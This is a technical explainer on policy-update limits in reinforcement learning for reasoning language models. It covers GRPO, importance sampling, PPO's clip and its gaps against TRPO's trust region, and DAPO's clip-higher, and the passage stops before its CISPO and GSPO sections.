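# Clip-higher, CISPO and GSPO: how reasoning reinforcement learning loosened PPO's limit on policy updates

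## Background: reinforcement learning on answers from an earlier policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which a language model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. It is the main way developers make reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. Most of these training runs use a descendant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO includes a rule, called the clip, that is meant to keep any one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

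In 2025 three groups changed PPO's limit on policy updates. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and two universities, raised the clip's upper bound. MiniMax introduced CISPO, which keeps learning from tokens that PPO would have ignored. Alibaba's Qwen team introduced GSPO, which applies the limit to whole answers instead of single tokens. How much each change loosens PPO's limit depends on what the limit was meant to restrain. PPO needs the limit because the answers in a training batch usually come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated.

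### From a group of answers to an update

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing the next action. Here the policy is the language model, viewed as a set of next-token probabilities and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from the policy, or the phase of training that generates these answers.

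The model trains on tasks whose results a program can check. In the training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model must give the final answer to a math problem in a fixed format, so that a simple rule can compare it with the known solution, and a compiler runs code against test cases. A second reward covers formatting, but nobody grades the reasoning. This training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

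A raw score says little until there is something to compare it with. PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict how well an answer is going at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and compared answers with one another, in a method named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the software samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ and gives answer $i$ the advantage

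$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

*DAPO* assigns a reward of +1 to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one. If one answer in a group of four is correct for the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the group's mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
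|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | +1 | +1.5 | +1.73 |
| 398 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
| 418 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |
| 406 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 |

The size of the advantage depends on how rare success was. With two right answers out of four, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. With one right out of sixteen, the right answer gets +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. He adds that these can be the hard prompts where a rare success is most informative.

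The update then goes token by token. In its plainest form, each token in answer $i$ contributes

$$\hat A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

to the gradient, the direction in which the software moves the weights. A positive advantage raises the token's log-probability and a negative one lowers it. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a clumsy detour inside a correct solution goes up along with the steps that mattered. Only averaging over many answers separates the two.

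If all four answers had been right, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would teach nothing. Variety within the group is therefore a resource, and researchers track it with entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_{w} \pi_\theta(w \mid \text{text so far}) \, \ln \pi_\theta(w \mid \text{text so far}),$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. An even choice between two tokens has entropy 0.69, a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06, and certainty has zero. In the first runs that *DAPO* reports, with unmodified PPO or GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. The field's name for this is entropy collapse, and it was the reason given for raising the clip's upper bound.

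### Why the answers go stale

The derivation of the policy gradient assumes that the answers come from the policy being updated. Keeping to that assumption would mean sampling a fresh batch of answers for every update, and sampling is the slow part of training. Lambert puts the length of a reasoning model's answers to hard problems at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, and one unusually long answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding machines helps little, because each answer must still be generated one token at a time. Developers therefore sample many answers at once and make several updates from them.

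In each round of sampling, *DAPO* draws 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, for a total of 8,192 answers. It splits these into mini-batches of 512 answers and makes one update per mini-batch, so each round feeds 16 updates. The policy that generated the answers is still the current one at the first update, but by the sixteenth its weights have already changed fifteen times. The version that generated the answers is called the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ (also the behavior policy or rollout policy), and the gap between it and the current policy is called staleness. Training is off-policy when this gap exists and on-policy when it doesn't.

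*DeepSeek-R1* reports the same numbers, 8,192 outputs split into 16 mini-batches. *DeepSeekMath* avoided staleness by updating the model only once after each round of sampling. Asynchronous training allows much more of it, because sampling and updating run at the same time on separate machines, and a single answer can contain tokens from different versions of the model. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, divided whole training runs into as few as four large rounds of sampling. With a relaxed clip and a rule that discards some of the updates from wrong answers, they matched or beat standard GRPO on five language models in about half the time. Their results suggest that staleness isn't harmful in itself, but it does make the training signal less accurate, and the software has to correct for that.

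### Importance sampling and the token ratio

The correction is importance sampling, a general method for estimating an average under one distribution $p$ from samples of another distribution $q$. Each sample gets the weight $p/q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x)\right].$$

Suppose that at some point in a solution the only possible next tokens are "so" and "wait". The old policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and after a few updates the current policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Answers that continue with "wait" are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. A thousand samples from the old policy contain about 200 with "wait", so their average score is about 0.2, but the current policy would average 0.4. Weighting each sample by its token's current probability divided by its old probability corrects the difference. Each "wait" gets a weight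 of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each "so" gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the weighted average is about 200 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.4.

In RL for language models this weight is the token ratio. For token $t$ of answer $i$ it is

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

The training objective multiplies the ratio by the advantage. The gradient of that product is $\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is the plain update from before multiplied by the ratio. A token whose probability has doubled since sampling therefore counts twice as much in the update, and a token with a ratio of 0.75 counts three quarters as much.

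At the first update after sampling, the current policy and the old policy have the same weights, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every token. That update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step weighted by the advantages. From the second update on, the ratios spread out around 1. In a 16-update schedule, a limit on the ratio has no effect on the first update but may affect the other fifteen. In the one-update schedule of *DeepSeekMath*, it would have no effect at all.

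Importance sampling is correct on average, but it can be very noisy. If a token had probability 0.001 under the old policy and has 0.1 now, its weight is 100, and that one sample can outweigh the rest of the batch. The noise is worse for whole answers because the reward belongs to the complete answer, so the exact weight is the product of all its token ratios. With 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000.

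Standard practice avoids the product and gives each token only its own ratio. Zheng and colleagues work out when that is legitimate. Write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If the $\delta_t$ are small enough,

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t,$$

and the token-by-token gradient approximates the gradient of the reward that the developers actually want to raise. For 1,000 tokens with $\delta_t = 0.0001$ the two sides are 1.105 and 1.100, which is fine. With $\delta_t = 0.01$ they are about 21,000 and 11. These are artificial cases, since real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but they show why closeness matters. The per-token method rests on the current policy staying near the old one, and nothing in the method itself keeps it there.

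### When the two engines disagree

The claim that the first ratio is exactly 1 assumed that one program computes both probabilities, but in practice developers use two. An inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, samples the answers, and a training engine, such as Megatron or FSDP, computes the gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the mismatch as the difference between the probabilities that the two engines, with identical weights, assign to the same token after the same text. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists as causes differences in summation order, in numerical precision and in which operations the software merges into one step. Summation order matters because computer arithmetic rounds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. *Defeating the Training-Inference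 Mismatch via FP16* (2025) adds that an inference engine generates tokens one at a time while a training engine processes a whole answer in parallel, a difference that is hard to eliminate.

The gap between the probabilities that the training and inference engines assign to the same token is small on average. But *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found some tokens where the two probabilities differed by nearly 1.0, which means that one engine assigned the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

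The total ratio between the current policy and the sampler therefore has two factors. Suppose the inference engine sampled a token with probability 0.20, and the training engine assigns it 0.19 under the same weights and 0.25 after some updates. The mismatch contributes 0.19/0.20 = 0.95, staleness contributes 0.25/0.19 = 1.32, and their product is 1.25. According to Lambert, careful implementations recompute the old probabilities in the training engine and handle the mismatch with a separate weight. The token ratio then starts at 1 and measures only staleness. Without this recomputation, the ratios are scattered around 1 before any update.

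An uncorrected numerical mismatch between sampling and training can make a run collapse. Zheng and colleagues removed the correction for this mismatch while training fully on-policy, which ruled out staleness as a cause. Training soon collapsed, and entropy dropped sharply. They had made the test deliberately harsh by using 8-bit arithmetic for sampling and 16-bit for training, so runs with a smaller mismatch may be less likely to collapse.

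Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models make both factors worse. An MoE model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. The router picks the experts with the highest scores, so when two scores are close, a rounding difference or a tiny weight change can cause different experts to compute the token's probability. The Qwen team's first remedy was routing replay, which holds the choice of experts fixed during the updates. The team then developed GSPO partly to avoid needing routing replay.

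### The old policy and the reference model

Many RL recipes also discourage the policy from moving far from a reference model, which is easy to confuse with the earlier policy that generated the answers. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the model as it stood when RL began. GRPO's original objective subtracts a penalty $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the KL divergence is the average log ratio between two distributions, taken over tokens drawn from the first. If the current policy gives "so" and "wait" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.10. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001, so the penalty in this example would be about 0.004 and 0.0001, respectively.

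The two models also change on different schedules. The software replaces the old policy with a new snapshot at every round of sampling, which in *DeepSeek-R1* means every 16 updates. The reference model in that paper stayed in place for 400 updates, or 25 rounds. A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far the policy drifts over a long stretch of training. Staying close to the old policy helps keep the answers in a single batch useful as evidence about the policy being updated. Even if the policy stays close to the latest snapshot at every step, it can end up very far from where it began.

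Reasoning recipes have often dropped the reference penalty. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Lambert adds that checkable rewards are harder to game than learned ones, which weakens the case for the penalty, and he lists Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the models trained without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left out the reference model because it did not fit alongside the policy in the memory of the two GPUs used for training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still uses a KL term, in a corrected form. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes ProRL, which keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model to a recent copy of the policy, since the accumulated divergence would otherwise dominate the objective and stall training.

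The KL formula does not specify which model the policy should be compared with. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch in small experiments, so there was no earlier model to serve as a reference, and the KL penalty was measured against the rollout policy instead. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rose during training in tasks where the only reward came at the end.

Most recipes, though, rely on PPO's clip to keep the new policy close to the old one. The clip switches off a token's gradient once its probability ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction the update pushes it. The usual value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, but *DeepSeek-R1* used 10 in its first RL stage, letting a token become eleven times as probable before the clip acts.

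## The trust region, and what PPO's clip enforces

PPO's clip replaces an older rule that directly limited the distance between the old and the new policy, and it takes less computation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proposed the older rule and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. TRPO's theory explains why policy updates need a limit, and therefore what PPO's simpler rule would have to achieve.

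### The surrogate and its error

Write $s$ for the text so far and $a$ for a possible next token. Let $A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ be the change in expected reward from choosing $a$ after $s$ instead of letting the old policy choose, when the old policy writes the rest of the answer either way. GRPO's advantage is a rough estimate of this quantity. The expected reward $J$ of a new policy is then exactly

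$$J(\pi_\theta) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s d_\theta(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a),$$

where $d_\theta(s)$ measures how often the new policy arrives at the text $s$.

A batch of old answers contains the texts the old policy reached, so it can't supply $d_\theta$. TRPO therefore maximizes a surrogate objective $L$, the same formula with the old frequencies $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ in place of the new ones. When the two policies are equal, $L$ and $J$ have the same value and the same gradient. A small enough step that raises $L$ thus also raises $J$, but this doesn't establish how small the step has to be.

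Suppose a solution has two places where the model can flip a sign, and the answer is correct if the model flips exactly one sign. The old policy flips each sign independently with probability 0.4, so it is right 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. Now suppose both probabilities rise together.

| New flip probability | Gain according to the surrogate | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | +0.4 points | +0.38 points |
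| 0.5 | +4 points | +2 points |
| 0.6 | +8 points | 0 |
| 0.7 | +12 points | −6 points |

Under the old policy, 60% of answers reach the second place without a flip, so flipping there appears to help. With the flip probability at 0.7, only 30% arrive without one, and a second flip ruins the other 70%. The surrogate doesn't reflect this change because it still weights partial answers by how often the old policy produced them.

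The trust region is the set of new policies close enough to the old one that the surrogate still predicts real improvement. In this example it ends just short of a flip probability of 0.6. Such a table is impossible to draw up for a real model with billions of weights, so the theory uses a general measure of distance between policies.

### TRPO's bound and constraint

One such measure is total variation (TV), the amount of probability mass that moves between two distributions:

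$$D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta) = \tfrac12 \sum_a \left|\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right|.$$

If "so" and "wait" go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the TV is 0.2. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 0.09 in this case. Schulman and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi_\theta) \ge L(\pi_\theta) - \frac{4 A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

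where $\alpha$ is the largest TV at any $s$, $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. TV squared never exceeds the KL divergence, so the bound also holds with the largest KL divergence in place of $\alpha^2$.

The right-hand side equals $J$ when the policy hasn't changed, so an algorithm that maximizes it in every round never makes the policy worse, apart from errors in estimating the advantages. But the penalty is large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of at most 1, the factor in front of $\alpha^2$ is 39,600, so a TV of only 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4. The TRPO paper notes that the penalty the theory recommends would make the steps very small.

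TRPO instead fixes a budget $\delta$ for the distance and lets the policy use all of it:

$$\max_\theta\, L(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \delta.$$

A trust region doesn't have to use KL. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines trust regions for the f-divergences, a family of distances that includes both TV and the KL divergence that TRPO constrains.

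A limit at every $s$ means one constraint for every text the model could write, which is too many to check. The practical version of TRPO instead limits the average KL over sampled texts. In the TRPO paper's experiments, this worked about as well as limiting the maximum, but the proof no longer applies, so even before PPO, the method people used had no strict guarantee of improvement. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a counterexample. If the policy changes drastically after one text that occurs with probability $p$, so that the KL there is 1, and does not change elsewhere, then the average KL is $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum is still 1.

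### PPO's objective as a mask

TRPO also needs second-order information about how the policy responds to its weights, which is expensive for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted something that ordinary gradient ascent could handle. They dropped the constraint and changed the objective instead. With $\rho$ for the token ratio and $\hat A$ for the advantage, PPO maximizes the average over sampled tokens of

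$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. These bounds are constants, so they have no gradient. PPO's objective uses the clipped term only when it is smaller than the unclipped term, which depends on the sign of the advantage and whether the ratio is above or below 1.

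| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | dropped |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | kept |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | dropped |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | kept |

When the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the two terms are equal and the token keeps its gradient. Outside that range, the token loses its gradient only if the ratio has already moved in the direction the advantage pushes. For example, a token from a good answer keeps its gradient if its probability has halved since sampling, because the update would raise that probability again. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum, which removes the gradient in these cases too, and it performed extremely badly.

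The whole rule fits into a mask $M$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat A > 0 \text{ and } \rho > 1+\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A < 0 \text{ and } \rho < 1-\varepsilon,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and each token contributes $M\,\rho\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to the gradient. This is the importance-weighted update with some tokens removed. No distance between the policies appears anywhere in it.

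### What the clip leaves open

The clip removes a token's gradient only after the token's ratio has passed the bound. When the ratios start at 1, the clip has no effect on the first update, and only the learning rate limits how far the policy moves. If that update doubles the probability of a token from a good answer, its ratio rises to 2. The clip then removes the token's gradient, but it doesn't bring the ratio back towards the bound of 1.2. Lambert says one to four updates per batch is common, so the unclipped first update can be a large part of the total.

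A clipped token's ratio can also keep moving. All tokens share the same weights, so an update meant for one token changes the probabilities of others. Suppose "wait" has a ratio of 1.25 in one good answer and 1.1 in several similar ones. The clip removes the gradient from the first answer's "wait", but the others still contribute gradients that raise the word's probability, and its probability in the first answer is likely to rise too. Wang and colleagues show that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves the clipped ratio further out, any sufficiently small step will do so. Momentum can have the same effect, because it carries over part of the optimizer's earlier steps into the current one.

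They counted how often this happens in over a million samples from standard reinforcement learning benchmarks. The condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task, and ratios went above 4 on almost all tasks even though the upper bound was 1.2. The networks were much smaller than language models, so the frequencies may not carry over, but the mechanism requires only shared weights. To fix this, they proposed reversing the gradient outside the bounds so that the update pushes the ratio back.

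Another gap is that the clip checks only the sampled token at each position, out of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Suppose the old policy gives "so", "wait" and "but" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new policy gives them 0.5, 0.0001 and 0.4999, and the sampled token is "so". The ratio for "so" is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect, yet 30% of the probability has moved and the KL divergence is about 2.2. As the new probability of "wait" approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, with three or more possible actions, keeping the sampled action's ratio within the bounds puts no limit on the KL divergence.

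The fourth gap is that the clip doesn't limit how heavily a token with a negative advantage can weigh in the update. Tokens with a positive advantage lose their gradient once their ratio exceeds 1.2, but tokens with a negative advantage lose it only when their ratio falls below 0.8, so their ratio has no upper limit. For example, if a token from a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and a ratio of 100, the gradient of its log-probability is multiplied by −58.

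Leaving the ratio unlimited for a bad token makes sense when the ratio reflects a real change in the policy, because a bad token that has become a hundred times as probable needs a strong correction. Li and colleagues object that in language-model training a very large ratio may instead come from disagreement between the inference and training engines, or from a mixture-of-experts model choosing different experts, so that the large correction responds to numerical noise. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes the gradient with the weight $\min(\rho, C)$ in place of $\rho$. Standard PPO has no such limit, which corresponds to $C = \infty$. The paper's larger training runs set $C$ to 5, including for the PPO-style baseline.

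### From token ratios to probability mass

The ratio does have an exact connection to TV. Multiply and divide each term in the definition of TV by the old probability:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12 \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \left|\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right| = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho - 1|\,\big].$$

TV is half the average distance of the ratio from 1, over tokens drawn from the old policy. In the "so" and "wait" example the ratios are 0.75 and 2, and ½ × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1) gives 0.2 again. Qi and colleagues conclude that when PPO checks whether $|\rho - 1|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, it is testing a one-sample estimate of the average. The estimate is right on average but poor for any single token. Here the estimated TV is 0.125 if "so" is drawn and 0.5 if "wait" is drawn.

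Averaging over thousands of sampled tokens would remove most of this noise and give a good estimate of the typical TV, but PPO applies its clip to each token separately, using that token's own ratio.

Suppose now that the clip did everything one might hope for, so that every token in the vocabulary had a ratio between $1-a$ and $1+b$. Let $u$ be the total old probability of the tokens that gained. They gained at most $bu$, and the remaining tokens lost at most $a(1-u)$. The mass gained equals the mass lost, and both equal the TV, so

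$$D_{\text{TV}} \le \min\big(bu,\ a(1-u)\big) \le \frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

The two limits are equal at $u = a/(a+b)$, which gives the last step. For $a = b = 0.2$, the bound is 0.10. Two tokens whose probabilities change from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4 reach this bound.

Therefore 0.10 is the most probability mass that could move at one position if PPO's usual bounds held for the whole vocabulary. They don't, so a sampled token's ratio can stay within the bounds while more than 0.10 moves. For example, if a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.73, its ratio is 0.81, but 0.17 of the probability mass has moved to other tokens.

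Even where the bounds hold, they treat rare and common tokens very differently. Li and colleagues point out in *BandPO* that a fixed bound on the ratio lets a token's probability change only in proportion to its old value. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token at 0.08 can rise by only 0.016 before the clip acts, although there is room for it to rise by 0.92. The upper bound has no effect on tokens that start above 0.83, because no probability can exceed 1. The ratio for a token at 0.9, for example, can't go above 1.11. Much of the dissatisfaction with the clip comes from this uneven treatment, and Qi and colleagues respond to it by testing the change in probability instead of the ratio.

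### The guarantee for a finite answer

TRPO's bound doesn't carry over directly to language models. Training on reasoning normally uses no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ and the penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a version for an answer of at most $T$ tokens with a single reward $R$ at the end. It starts from a surrogate for the improvement,

$$L' = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big],$$

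which has the same gradient as the importance-weighted objective with the raw reward in place of the advantage. With $\xi$ for the largest absolute reward and $D_{\max}$ for the largest TV after any text, their theorem gives

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L' - 2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2.$$

For very short answers this is a reasonable estimate. The sign-flipping example has $T = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, and raising the flip probability from 0.4 to 0.7 makes $D_{\max}$ 0.3. The penalty is then 0.36, twice the surrogate's actual error of 0.18, which is the difference between the predicted gain of 12 points and the actual loss of 6.

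Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and the penalty grows with the square of the length. With 1,000 tokens, rewards of at most 1 and the TV of 0.1 that the usual clip bounds would permit in the best case, it comes to

$$2 \times 1{,}000 \times 999 \times 0.1^2 = 19{,}980.$$

The guarantee then limits the fall in average reward to about 20,000, but the average reward can't fall by more than 2 anyway. The guarantee therefore provides no useful limit even with PPO's original clip.

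The reason is that two slightly different policies soon write different texts. TRPO's proof uses the fact that two distributions with a TV of $\alpha$ can be sampled together so that they produce the same token with probability $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 at every token, the chance that the two policies have written the same text is below 10% after 22 tokens and around $10^{-46}$ after 1,000. Advantages estimated on the old policy's texts may then be of little use for judging the texts the new policy writes.

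The same theorem contains a second penalty, $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the TVs along an answer. It grows only linearly with length and equals 400 for the same numbers. This penalty gives a tighter limit on the damage an update can do, but it can never guarantee an improvement. By the TV identity, $L'$ is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, so $L'$ minus the penalty is never positive.

The quadratic version can be positive, but only for much smaller changes. $L'$ is at most $2\,\xi\, T D_{\max}$, and this limit exceeds the penalty only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For 1,000 tokens, the TV must be at most 0.001 after every possible text. To ensure this, a symmetric clip that held for the whole vocabulary would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.002, a hundredth of the usual value. For 10,000 tokens, it would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0002.

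Li and colleagues treat the quadratic bound as the classical result and derive tighter ones. In their main example, an answer has 4,096 tokens and the KL divergence at each token is at most 0.0001. The classical bound then allows an error of 1,677 on a reward that never exceeds 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with additional assumptions about TV, but both figures also assume that the KL divergence for the entire answer is only 0.01. The permitted error is still several times the largest possible reward, although they present the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee for long answers.

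They also object that masking a token that has already moved too far doesn't bring the policy back into the trust region, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. All of these bounds depend on how far apart the two policies are, and removing a token from the loss changes the direction of the next update but not the current distance between them. They propose discarding the whole answer when the KL divergence at any position in it exceeds a limit.

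### The clip as a brake

A defender of PPO could reply that the clip was never meant to provide a guarantee. The bounds cover the worst possible pair of policies, in which every change compounds the others, and ordinary training may be far from that case. The clip removes gradients from the tokens that have already moved furthest in the intended direction, which should slow the policy down even if it can't stop it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PPO tends to keep ratios from going too far outside the clip range. Their earlier work also found that the width of this range affects how large the KL divergence becomes, so $\varepsilon$ loosely controls the distance between policies.

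The original PPO experiments support the defence. Schulman and colleagues compared several limits on policy updates, using seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best setting | 0.74 |
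| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |

Repeated updates without any limit scored worse on average than acting at random, though this was because of one task, a running robot called half-cheetah. The clip scored highest, with the KL penalties close behind. The results are strong evidence for limiting updates in some way, but weaker evidence for limiting the ratio in particular. In the first update on another task, the clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy, so it favoured a small step without computing the divergence.

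For language models, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen found that the need for clipping depends on how many updates training makes from each batch. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With one update per batch, the most stable method was a plain policy gradient with importance weights and no clip. Once they split each batch into several updates, stable training required both clipping and routing replay. As one would expect, the clip does nothing at the first update and matters more as the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples. Clipping alone was not enough to keep this model stable, and other training runs have also collapsed with a clip in place.

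So PPO's clip doesn't enforce a trust region in TRPO's sense, but it does slow the policy's movement. Saying that a new rule "loosens the trust region" is imprecise, so it helps to split the rule's effect into the four questions below. Three concern the rule itself. The fourth needs measurements, because the learning rate, the number of updates per batch and the shared weights also determine where the policy ends up.

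| Question | PPO with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Which tokens lose their gradient? | Those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2, and those with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8 |
| How large can a token's weight get? | 1.2 for a positive advantage, unlimited for a negative one |
| How much probability mass can move at one position? | 0.10 if every token in the vocabulary stays within the bounds, which the clip does not ensure |
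| How far apart are the policies when researchers measure them in training? | Ratios above 4 on most benchmark tasks in Wang and colleagues' tests |

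## Clip-higher: raising the upper bound on the ratio

ByteDance's Seed team and its university partners released *DAPO* in March 2025. It gives PPO's clip two widths instead of one, so that each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28.$$

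The paper's change, called clip-higher, raises the upper bound on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8. A token from a good answer now keeps its gradient until its probability has grown by 28% since sampling, and its weight in the update can reach 1.28. Tokens from wrong answers are unaffected, because the upper bound never removed their gradients.

### The argument for a higher ceiling

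The argument for clip-higher starts from the entropy collapse in the team's early runs. A nearly deterministic policy keeps sampling the same answer, so it is unlikely to find a better one.

*DAPO* traces part of this to the upper bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip acts. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above any possible probability, so the token can rise even to 0.999. *DAPO* calls the first an exploration token and the second an exploitation token, and argues that the clip restricts only the exploration token.

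In training, the tokens whose gradients the upper bound removed had a mean probability below 0.2, which supports the complaint that the bound mostly restricts rare tokens. This result is partly expected from how ratios behave. A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, and adding 0.5 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.01 to about 0.016, a ratio of 1.64, which is far past the bound. The same addition raises a probability of 0.9 to about 0.94, a ratio of only 1.04, which is well inside it.

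The evidence that this clipping lowers entropy is weaker. Knowing which tokens the clip stops doesn't establish that those tokens were useful or that stopping them reduced entropy. A rare token in a correct answer may open a new approach to the problem, or it may just be an odd choice of word. *DAPO* bases the causal claim on a comparison of training with and without the higher bound. The higher bound kept entropy up and made the sampled answers more varied. Later experiments tested the link between clipping and entropy more directly.

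The paper associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, and reports that the best results came with a slow upward trend in entropy.

### Why the lower bound stayed where it was

DAPO raised only the upper bound on the ratio. It kept $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2, arguing that a larger value would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero and so shrink the range of answers the model can produce.

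If the probability of a token from wrong answers fell to exactly 0.8 of its previous value in every round of sampling, it would take 11 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.001. With $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.28, it would take about seven. Lowering a token's probability too far is also harder to undo than raising it too far. A token whose probability is too high is sampled often, so training on the wrong answers that contain it will lower its probability again. But a token at 0.0001 is so rarely sampled that it has almost no chance of appearing in a rewarded answer, which is what would raise its probability.

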